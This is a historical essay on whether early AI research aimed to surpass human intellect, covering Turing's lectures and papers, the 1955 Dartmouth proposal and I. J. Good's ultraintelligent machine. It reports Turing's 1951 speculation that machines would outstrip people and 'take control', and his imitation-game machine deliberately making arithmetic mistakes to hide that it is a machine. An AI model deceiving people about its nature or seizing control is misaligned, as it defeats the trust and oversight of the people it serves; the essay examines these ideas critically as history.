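# Exceeding human intellect as an early aim of artificial intelligence, and I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

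## Four aims and the words used for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving a theorem, holding a conversation or learning from a mistake. The name dates from 1955, but the research began a few years earlier, at about the time the first electronic computers started to work. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Companies have since taken up the aim of building such a machine, under newer names. It is less clear whether AI research began as an attempt to exceed the human mind or whether its founders wanted something more modest.

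In *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh traces the field to a promise that computers would quickly "outstrip" human minds at reasoning and a claim that building artificial minds would shed light on human ones. Either aim could be met without the other. A machine might reason better than anyone alive without teaching psychologists anything, and an accurate model of a muddled reasoner would be useful to psychologists even though it would make a poor assistant.

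This section distinguishes four aims, which the game of checkers can illustrate. A program *simulates* human thought if it chooses its moves by the same steps as a human player, including the oversights. It *matches* people if it plays as well as good players do, by whatever method, and *exceeds* them if no human player can beat it. A machine *amplifies* human thought if a person still chooses the moves but plays better than she could alone because the machine works out where each move would lead.

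*The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) retells the history of computer checkers, which shows that a program can exceed human players without simulating them. Arthur Samuel of IBM began his program in the early 1950s partly to find out how people play and learn, and quite early on it was beating him. Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta started in 1989, did not try to imitate human strategy. It looked at least 19 moves ahead and stored the outcome of all 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces on the board. By 2007 Schaeffer's group had worked out a perfect line of play, which ends in a draw, so no human opponent can now do better than draw.

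Chinook can only play checkers. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, and nobody thinks this shows that machines have exceeded human intellect. So a founder who predicted a machine chess champion was predicting much less than one who expected machines to outdo people across nearly all intellectual work. A claim that machines will match people can also be narrow or broad. "Human-level AI" now means a machine that matches people across nearly all such work, but the older texts have no fixed name for it, and readers often have to work out from context how broad a claim the writer was making.

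### The machines and the methods

The first of four recurring pieces of technical background is the stored-program computer. *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980) describes it as a machine with an internal store that holds both instructions and data. The machine can alter the contents of this store as it runs, and can vary its actions according to the data it processes. The mathematician John von Neumann first described this design in early 1945, and a chronology in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* dates the first working example to 21 June 1948, at Manchester. Because instructions are stored as numbers, a program can change them, including its own. That makes it at least conceivable for a machine to learn, or to improve itself, without an engineer rebuilding it.

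Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its basic example is a device that steers itself toward a goal, such as a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off. According to Haigh, von Neumann was writing his 1945 computer design while in talks with a group that hoped to charter a "Teleological Society" based on the idea that organisms and machines were fundamentally equivalent. The society never formed, but its proponents relaunched the effort as cybernetics. At a series of conferences that the Macy Foundation sponsored from 1946 to 1953, they argued over how brains relate to computers and whether machines could learn from their surroundings.

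The same circle produced the neural network, a system of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change with experience, so that one trains it instead of writing out its rules. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had prepared the way by treating the nerve cell as an on-off switch, and therefore as equivalent to a statement in formal logic. Von Neumann borrowed terms from biology, calling his logic elements neurons, the computer's parts organs and its store a memory. But he later held, in the lectures he was writing when he fell terminally ill in 1955, that real neurons mix analog and digital mechanisms and so are not simply switches.

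Heuristic programming started from reasoning rather than from nerves. In the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked out on paper at the end of 1955, the search for a proof is a tree in which each branch is a possible next step. Such trees grow very fast. Ten choices at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences to try. The program therefore uses rules of thumb (heuristics) to drop branches that look unpromising, at the risk of dropping a good one. People seem to do something similar, and Newell and Simon hoped that the program would both solve problems and show how people solve them.

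### From "electronic brain" to "AGI"

The idea that machines would overtake people is older than artificial intelligence research. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots destroy the human race. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum LessWrong, groups John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) with Butler's letter.

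In 1946, eighty-three years after printing Butler's letter, the same newspaper ran *An "Electronic Brain"*, a dispatch from London on a dinner speech to radio engineers by Admiral Lord Mountbatten. He said the electronic brain would enormously expand the scope of the human one. According to him, a machine already in use took four seconds to calculate a missile trajectory that had taken a mathematician ten days, and the reference library of the future would be a memory machine the size of a large desk. These are all examples of amplification. But Mountbatten also spoke of machines that would exercise "choice and judgment" and play chess, which sounds more like matching, and he does not seem to have distinguished the two aims.

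He was using a stock phrase. In *Another question* (2009), a mailing-list thread among historians of computing, Allan Olley reported that quick searches had turned up "mechanical brain" for a planetarium's control system in 1930, "electronic brain" for a gunsight in 1944, and "super-brain" in Harvard's publicity for a calculator the same year. Each of these machines did one job or a narrow range of jobs, so nobody could have meant that they were about to surpass humans in general intellect.

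The physicist Douglas Hartree still objected, and *The Times* published his protest on 7 November 1946, within a week after Mountbatten's speech was reported. As Gonçalves recounts in *Can machines think?*, Hartree feared that the public would take such equipment to "think for itself", when the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. The word "brain" suggested that the machines could think, but left open whether they could surpass people.

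Edmund Berkeley (1949), in *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, argued instead that machines can think. He reasoned that we call it thinking when a person adds 12 and 8, reads a signpost and chooses a road, or finds an address on a map of Kalamazoo, and that machines can also add, choose between two procedures according to whether a number is bigger than 3, and store and search a street list. He defined a mechanical brain as any machine that handles information, transfers it automatically from one part to another, and has flexible control over the order of its operations. Haigh notes that, by this standard, readers could build a thinking machine at home from some relays, two light bulbs and two paper-tape readers.

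Haigh reads Berkeley as forecasting that later machines would quickly match the human brain and eventually outstrip it, but "giant" in his label referred only to powers such as 5,000 additions a second. Berkeley wrote that the book came from a desire to see people use their knowledge better, which puts him closer to the amplifiers than his title suggests. According to Penn State's description of Yood's research, the brain metaphor still made people anxious about their jobs, and the business-machine industry responded with a publicity campaign and testimony before Congress.

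"Thinking machine", the other half of Berkeley's title, lasted longer. The mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950 with the question "Can machines think?" He immediately replaced it with another, arguing that settling the meaning of "think" by common usage would amount to taking a Gallup poll. The psychologist George Miller still called an essay *Thinking machines* in 1966. The phrase only distinguishes machines that think from those that don't, so a machine could qualify without being very intelligent.

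Turing had earlier chosen "intelligent machinery", the title of his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Its abstract describes ways to make machinery "show intelligent behaviour" through something like schooling, with rewards and punishments. The abstract sets no level for the machine to reach, and neither does the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy introduced in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In Haigh's view, that name worked as a brand, loose enough to cover many topics, and also marked a retreat. If every computer already thought, AI would have no special problem to work on, so it had to assume that only activities that were hard to program should count as thought.

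Researchers in Britain also used other names. A 1958 symposium was called "Mechanisation of Thought Processes", and Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing, launched the "Machine Intelligence" workshops at Edinburgh in 1965. Like McCarthy's term, neither phrase refers to surpassing people. The aim of amplifying human intellect acquired its own names in the same years, including "intelligence amplifier", which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used in 1956.

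Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 is the first of these terms to include surpassing people in its definition. It stayed in use for years, and lukeprog quotes Julius Lukasiewicz using it in 1974 and Good himself using it in 1982. "Superintelligence", now the usual word for intellect far above the best human level in nearly all fields, replaced it later. By 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the newer word in a title, "How Long Before Superintelligence?" "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has been current only since the 2000s. It refers to human-like breadth, which a machine could have without exceeding anyone. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, complained about the lack of breadth before the term AGI caught on. American Scientist reports that he told an interviewer in the late 1990s that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

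Before 1965 nobody had a word for exceeding the human mind, but some people may still have wanted to do it. In 1951 Turing gave a talk under the neutral title "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" and said in it that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The names people used are weak evidence of their aims, and what they wrote under those names is better evidence, though its strength varies.

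### Texts, newspapers and memories

The best evidence is what the person wrote at the time, in their own words, because later writers tend to substitute other terms. lukeprog's timeline describes a 1959 paper by Good as being on "machine superintelligence", but the passage it quotes uses neither that word nor "ultraintelligent". Good wrote of a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one. The substitution may be fair, but it makes the early literature look more uniform than it was. The change is subtler in the abstract of Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, which says that Turing stressed the computer's potential to "outperform humans intellectually". It quotes Turing's 1950 phrase that machines should "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which does not imply that they would win. Turing's 1951 talk suggests that Gonçalves has him right, but the 1950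 phrase alone would not show it.

Even a text from the period can mislead readers about influence. Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, first appeared in print in 1968, according to its online edition. Although it is excellent evidence of what Turing thought when he wrote it, it is a very poor guide to what the Americans who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had read.

Some press quotations are much easier to trace than others. On 7 November 1946 the *Daily Telegraph* reported Turing as foreseeing a time, possibly in thirty years, when asking a machine a question would be as easy as asking a man. The wording is the reporter's, but Gonçalves can give the date and occasion and compare the report with what Turing said in a lecture three months later. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Heritage, quotes Minsky as saying in 1967 that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us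 as pets" and has Simon promising "around the same time" that machines would do any human work by 1985, but it names no paper, speech or interview for either line. If Minsky did make the remark about pets, and wasn't joking, he was declaring that machines were about to exceed people. His 1961 sentence about an era "quite possibly dominated" by problem-solving machines is more cautious, but it is better evidence because he put it in a signed paper.

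Memoirs come last, though they are often the most quotable. The well-known line about the Logic Theorist, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine", is Simon's own account of what he told a class in January 1956. Haigh takes it from the autobiography Simon published in 1991, 35 years later, so the wording may not be exact. Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and only doctoral student, left a recollection of the 1950 paper that appeared in 1996, and Gonçalves puts it at the head of his article. Gandy said that Turing wrote the paper quickly, as "propaganda", and read passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. This doesn't establish what Turing meant by any particular sentence, but if it is accurate, it affects how to read the paper, because someone writing propaganda may say more or less than he believes.

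## Turing's lectures and papers, 1947 to 1952

Alan Turing spoke or wrote about intelligent machines every year from 1947 to 1952. Depending on the occasion, he wanted a machine that could imitate a person or one that could compete with people. In two talks in 1951, he also considered what would happen if machines became more intelligent than their makers.

### Replacements and rivals

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The passages quoted by Gonçalves (2023) in *Irony with a Point* are mostly about jobs. Turing divided the people around the machine into "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it with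 cards. He said the machine would in time take over from both. It could replace the masters because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write it down as instructions. Turing suspected the masters would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

Turing said that this led naturally to the question of how far a machine could in principle "simulate human activities". His stated aim in 1947 was therefore imitation. Machines would replace people at work as a consequence, but they did not have to be cleverer than the people they replaced. This fits his 1946 letter to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, in which he said he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in practical computing.

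Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", which Copeland considers in effect the first manifesto of AI, introduced the idea of rivalry. It listed five objections to intelligent machines, the first being an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have "any rivals in intellectual power". Turing thought this unwillingness was as common among intellectuals as among anyone else, since they had more to lose. He compared the prospect to being superseded by another animal species, which he said would be almost as disagreeable and was indisputably possible in theory. He called the objection "purely emotional" and declined to refute it, adding that actually producing the machines would probably have some effect on people who held it. He was describing other people's fear of being overtaken, and did not say that the work aimed to overtake them.

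Another objection was based on Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Some people concluded that machines have limits that minds do not. Turing replied, in a passage quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), that this argument assumes a machine that must not make errors, and "this is not a requirement for intelligence". He wanted a machine that could make mistakes and learn from them. His model was the cortex of a human infant, which he described as an "unorganised machine" that suitable training could organise.

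### The imitation game and the forecast

In June 1949, Turing told *The Times* that a machine might enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950 after he had moved to Manchester, ends with much the same hope, but its central test measures how well a machine can imitate a human.

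In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

A machine can lose the imitation game by outperforming people. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The mistake is presumably deliberate, because Turing explained later in the paper that a machine would put mistakes into its arithmetic so that its accuracy would not reveal it as a machine. He also admitted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very unlike what a man does. He called this objection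 "a very strong one", but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. Copeland, introducing Turing's paper, concludes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. A machine far more intelligent than any person would have to hide that fact to pass, so the test cannot show whether anyone has built one.

Turing believed that in about fifty years' time it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits so that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That capacity is about 125 megabytes, or some six thousand times the figure he gave for the Manchester machine. A 70 per cent limit means that a computer would fool interrogators at least three times in ten in a short conversation. Someone guessing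 at random would be wrong half the time, so the forecast did not require the computer to be indistinguishable from a person. Turing also believed that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) argues against reading the test literally. Turing's 1950 paper gives him some support, since Turing varied the rules and said he was asking about imaginable computers rather than existing ones. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". He seems to have meant at least his forecast as something that could turn out false.

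### Teaching a child machine

The forecast left Turing with the problem of how to write the program. He could write about a thousand digits a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. (They would produce about 1.1 billion digits in that time, working every day.) He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it.

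Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to cure it.

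Turing proposed teaching the machine partly by reward and punishment. It would be less likely to repeat what it had done just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat what had led to a reward. Turing noted that this did not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also saw that the method was very slow, because a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He wrote that a child "would probably feel very sore indeed" if he had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess.

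The machine would therefore also need to take orders in some symbolic language. If it has stored the statements that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer the order. The builder has designed the machine to carry out an order once it counts as well established. Turing reported that he had taught one child machine "a few things", but that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

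Turing also wanted a random element. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and many kinds would probably do. A systematic search may have to go through a long stretch with no solutions, whereas random choices can land anywhere and require no record of what has been tried.

Turing gave his fullest description of the machine's memory the following year, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He imagined a chronological list of every statement made to or by the machine, every move it had made and every card it had played. The machine would also have "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times they were used, and another might hold patterns that had occurred on a Go board. To make a choice, the machine would look up the features of its situation, find what it had done in similar cases and see how things had turned out.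 If the precedents disagreed, it could at first follow the majority. Much later in its education, it might investigate this rule and replace it with a better one.

The teacher in this version is a schoolmaster with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. So that nobody could cheat by steering the machine into a form designed in advance, Turing barred the schoolmaster from any detailed knowledge of its workings and barred the mechanic who built it from teaching. The random element is now a tape of 0s and 1s. An experimenter could fake, say, ten of the choices the tape controlled. Ten binary choices have 1,024 possible outcomes, so about one unfaked machine in 1,024 would make the same choices by luck and develop as far.

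All of this describes how to bring a machine up to the level of an educated person. Turing came closest to going further in the 1950 paper, where he wrote that a machine could help write its own programs, predict the effect of altering its own structure and modify its programs after observing the results. But he was answering the claim that a machine cannot be "the subject of its own thought", and he did not suggest that such changes would produce superior intelligence.

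### The supercritical mind

While answering Lady Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people order it to do, Turing compared minds to atomic piles, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, each neutron releases more than one other on average, and the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a "smallish proportion" were supercritical, so that one idea could grow into a whole theory. He considered animal minds definitely sub-critical, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

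If each idea leads on average to half an idea, as in a subcritical mind, a single suggestion produces about one further idea in total. If each leads to two, as in a supercritical mind, the tenth generation alone contains 1,024. The number of ideas grows, but the mind that has them does not change. Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good later made the stronger claim that the ability of machines would itself grow. Since some people are already supercritical, a supercritical machine would be as inventive as they are, but not necessarily more so. Turing did not say whether anyone could build one, and he described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

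### Outstripping "our feeble powers"

Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" for *The '51 Society*, a radio programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. According to the introduction to the talk in *The Essential Turing*, a panel discussed each guest's presentation, and its regular members included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing's main claim was still that machines could imitate people, or at most match them. He said they could "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely", and that their output would deserve about as much attention as a person's.

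At the end, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do keeping up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could make themselves cleverer by talking to each other. He concluded that people would have to expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

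The two reasons Turing gave are not enough to support that conclusion. A machine that never dies can go on learning for longer than a person, and machines that talk to each other can share what they have learned. But people, though mortal, also accumulate and share knowledge through books and universities. Turing needed to show that machines would do this much better, and he didn't. He also gave no grounds for saying it would "not take long". In 1948 he had said that educating a human being may take twenty years or more, and a machine that learned from a human schoolmaster might be no quicker. He could have made a better argument from two points he mentioned in his 1950 paper, but he used neither here. One was that the relevant parts of computers worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and the other was that machines could modify their own programs.

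Turing gave even less support for the step from intelligence to control, offering only a comparison with a satirical novel. He did not explain why a machine would try to rule anyone or how it could. The machine he described has no hands or feet, spends most of its time on games, communicates by typewriter, and learns its goals from the man who operates its pleasure and pain keys.

He was more careful in "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC first aired on 15 May 1951. The talk was mainly about whether a computer could imitate a brain, but he added that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He thus allowed that machines could be more intelligent than people and still be under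 their control. If the danger came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". This is consistent with the earlier talk, because the millennium is a limit on when machines might surpass people, while "not take long" refers to the interval after machine thinking has begun. In the second talk he described being surpassed as a danger, which suggests that it was not his aim.

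In January 1952 Turing returned to the BBC for a discussion with Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) gives the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January. The aim was again imitation, and a machine would pass only if its pretence of being a man was "reasonably convincing". Turing now estimated that this would take about a hundred years, which Gonçalves takes to mean around the 2050s.

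That is twice the period he had given in 1950, but he had not necessarily become less confident. In the earlier forecast, the interrogator had only five minutes, and the machine succeeded if he was wrong three times in ten. A "reasonably convincing" pretence may well require more. When Newman remarked that a program to analyse every variation in chess would take thousands of millions of years to run, Turing agreed that the time required involved "all the real technical difficulty". Neither forecast gives a date for machines that surpass people.

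Few readers at the time could have compared these statements. Copeland notes in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper that the broadcasts of 15 May 1951 and January 1952 remained unpublished until 1999.

### Jefferson and Polanyi

Jefferson had attacked the idea of thinking machines in his Lister Oration, a lecture to surgeons in London on 9 June 1949. He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. Gonçalves shows that Jefferson also thought the idea suited "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious belief.

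Turing answered that, taken to its extreme, this demand would mean that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would apply to other people, but with them we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends a line of its sonnet, explaining that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance. In another study, Gonçalves argues that the man and woman in the imitation game were also a reply to Jefferson, who had suggested that gendered behaviour depends on sex hormones.

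Jefferson's objection concerns whether a machine has feelings and sets no limit on what it can do. A computer could write better sonnets than any poet and still fail his test. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, was one of the few critics to consider that machines might surpass people. In a letter to *The Times*, he urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme and warned that the machines could be hostile.

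Polanyi's objection was more abstract. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, a set of rough notes on a Manchester philosophy seminar of 27 October 1949, records his argument that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet, and that it would be impossible to discover the program inside even quite a simple machine. He supported the second point in his 1950 paper with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict new ones. The example shows that failing to find rules is poor evidence that there are none, but it does not show that the mind has any, which was the point at issue. The notes record no agreement between the two men.

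### How serious was Turing?

The same notes show that Turing joked readily about these questions. When Jefferson doubted that human beings go back over their steps after reaching a contradiction, Turing said that mathematicians do, and someone quietly asked whether mathematicians were human beings. Turing had also told *The Times* that a sonnet by a machine "will be better appreciated by another machine". The *British Medical Journal* concluded that he probably did not mean this too seriously, and scholars have since disagreed about how seriously to take his other remarks.

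Copeland dismissed the endings of both 1951 talks as "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot reads them as "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though she grants that it has "a serious edge". Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges saw in him something of Frankenstein and "the proud irresponsibility of pure science", while Drew McDermott thought Turing was "his own Mary Shelley", since he gave the warnings himself. Gonçalves, who collects these readings, rejects the idea that Turing was merely joking and calls the remarks satire. He argues that Turing believed machines could surpass people and was satirizing intellectuals who protected their own standing. In this account, machines would turn the intellectuals' work into ordinary mechanical work and so help to spread power more evenly.

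Good evidence supports the first half of this. Turing returned to the fear of rivals in 1948, 1950 and 1951, and in the talk of 15 May he discussed it soberly and conditionally, giving a rough date. He also attacked intellectuals throughout the series, from the masters and their gibberish in 1947 to the people afraid for their jobs in 1951. Denis Williams, a friend from King's College, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", so it is risky to dismiss a remark because it is funny.

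The utopian half of the argument is weaker. Gonçalves relies on Turing's phrase "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams", and applies it to a long list of human abilities, including kindness, humour and falling in love. In the 1950 paper, the phrase directly follows the sentences about machines that modify their own programs, and most naturally refers to such machines. Gonçalves also cites a joke that Newman recalled after Turing's death, about proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning, to show that private individuals would own the machines. When Turing spoke in May 1951 of being humbled, he meant the whole human species.

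More recently, Agência FAPESP, the news service of the São Paulo Research Foundation, quoted Gonçalves as saying that Turing believed technology should serve society as a whole and "not just the economic interests of an elite". Turing may well have thought so, but the closest he came to saying it in the lectures and papers was to warn that the masters might refuse to let the machine take their jobs.

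## The Dartmouth proposal of 1955

In August 1955, three and a half years after Turing's last broadcast on thinking machines, four researchers in the United States asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on the subject. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, their application contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence". Many people treat the resulting meeting, held at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956, as the start of the field and so tend to look in the application for the field's original aim.

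John McCarthy, who had the idea for the meeting, was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and shared responsibility for the design of its 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a "2 month, 10 man study". They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in one summer.

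### The conjecture

The Dartmouth proposal based the study on the conjecture that someone could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so exactly that "a machine can be made to simulate it". This combines the claim that intelligence can be described precisely with the claim that a machine can do whatever has been described in this way.

The Dartmouth proposal supported its second claim by arguing that if a machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate that machine. Once someone had described a feature of intelligence as exactly as an engineer describes a machine, only the programming would remain. The proposal offered no evidence for its first claim, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described this exactly, and rightly called it a conjecture. Michael Polanyi had denied much the same thing in Manchester in 1949, when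 he argued that a mind cannot be fully specified. The words "in principle" also leave open how long the description might take.

"Simulate" has a looser meaning here than in the checkers example, where a program simulated a player only if it chose its moves by the same steps. When McCarthy and colleagues wrote of a computer simulating another machine, they meant that it would do the same job. In his research plan, Rochester accepts either copying the brain or writing any program that works. The conjecture is therefore about machines that can do what people do, whether or not they do it the same way.

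If a program reproduced every feature of human intelligence, a fast enough computer running it would exceed people by thinking faster. The Dartmouth proposal doesn't draw this inference. It says that the computers of 1955 might be too slow, and their memories too small, to simulate many of the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of them.

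### Seven topics, including self-improvement

After stating the conjecture, the four promised to look for ways to get machines to improve themselves, to use language, to form concepts and abstractions, and to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". People already do all of these things. The word "now" suggests they expected machines to take over some human work, but a machine can take over a job without doing it better than anyone alive.

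The proposal then lists seven topics, with a short paragraph on each. The first, on computers, contains the argument about simulating machines. The second, on language, speculates that people do much of their thinking by manipulating words, using rules for reasoning and for making conjectures. On this view, people generalize by adopting a new word, with rules about what sentences containing it imply and what implies them. For instance, someone who adopts the word "mammal" can go from "whales are mammals" to "whales have lungs" without examining a whale. The proposal concedes that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out any examples.

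One topic in the proposal was how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Another was the size of a calculation. If a machine can check whether a proposed answer to a problem is right, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order, but this is usually hopelessly slow. Explaining exactly why the method is bad requires a measure of efficiency, which, according to the proposal, requires a theory of how complex different functions are. The proposal also aimed to classify kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine could form them from sensory data. The last topic was creativity, which the proposal suggested might differ from competent but unimaginative thinking only by some randomness, guided by intuition. Turing had given his child machine a random element for a similar reason.

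The proposal covers its fifth topic, self-improvement, in three sentences. It says that a "truly intelligent machine" will probably "carry out activities which may best be described as self-improvement", that some schemes for this exist and deserve further study, and that self-improvement can probably be studied abstractly too.

The Dartmouth proposal predicts that an intelligent machine would "probably" improve itself. It treats self-improvement as something intelligent machines do, not as a means of reaching a higher level of intelligence, and it does not specify whether the machine would improve its knowledge, its program or the design of its successors. People also improve themselves, by practising and studying, and usually stay within the human range. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, made ten years later, needs at least two premises that the proposal does not include: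 that each improvement makes the next one easier, and that the improvements continue past the human level. Readers who already know Good's argument can easily read it into the proposal.

### What each of the four planned to do

Most readers now probably read a shortened version of the proposal. AI Magazine's 2006 reprint of the text by McCarthy and colleagues omits the individual research plans for brevity. The plans are more revealing than the opening paragraph because each man had to explain what he would spend the summer on.

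Shannon proposed to apply information theory to computers and brain models, for example to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. He also proposed to design a series of simple artificial environments, each with a model brain adapted to it, and to make both gradually more complex. He observed that people discussing mechanized intelligence often think of the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He wanted to begin instead with an environment that was neither complex nor hostile.

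Minsky started from a machine that learns by trial and error and is told whether it has succeeded. He thought it would progress painfully slowly unless it could form abstractions of what it senses and of what its actions bring about. If it paired the two correctly, it would build an internal model of its surroundings, and could try out solutions to a problem in the model before acting. Its first real attempt would then look rather clever to an observer, and Minsky wrote that the behaviour would have to be regarded as "imaginative". He hoped to be close to programming such a machine by the following summer.

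McCarthy wanted to study how language relates to intelligence. He noted that English had advantages over every formal language described by then. Arguments in English can be short, and a speaker can refer to himself and comment on his own progress with a problem. He hoped to construct an artificial language with these properties, in which someone could program a machine "to learn to play games well and do other tasks".

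Rochester came closest to the idea of a machine that goes further than people have. He asked how to make a machine show originality, and one of his examples was a scientific problem that nobody in the culture has been able to solve. Following the psychologist Kenneth Craik, he supposed that people think by running little engines in the brain that simulate the world and predict the results of an action. When every reasonable action fails, the engine must be slightly wrong, and the thinker has to modify it in a way that accepted wisdom would not suggest. Purely random changes would take too long, since only a tiny fraction of them help. If a program executed a random instruction once in every 10,000 steps, Rochester expected chaos and then a halt. The thinker needs a hunch, "something unexpected but not altogether reasonable". A machine would probably also need randomness to overcome "the shortsightedness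 and prejudices of the programmer".

Rochester wanted a machine that could find things its programmer would have missed. But he was describing how human scientists solve problems that have defeated everyone before them, so his machine would only match an original scientist, on some limited class of problems. He was also the only one of the four to comment on how long success might take. He thought that either copying the brain or writing programs for real problems would probably work eventually, but that it was unclear "how many years or generations it would take".

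### The grant and the meeting

The four asked for $13,500. The largest item was $7,200 for six salaries of $1,200 each, and the rest was for two graduate students, travel, rent, a secretary and contingencies. (The listed items add up to only $13,000.) Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, replied on 30 November 1955, offering $7,500 for five weeks. In the letter, which the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, he wrote that "this new field of mathematical models for thought" was still hard to grasp clearly and justified "a modest gamble".

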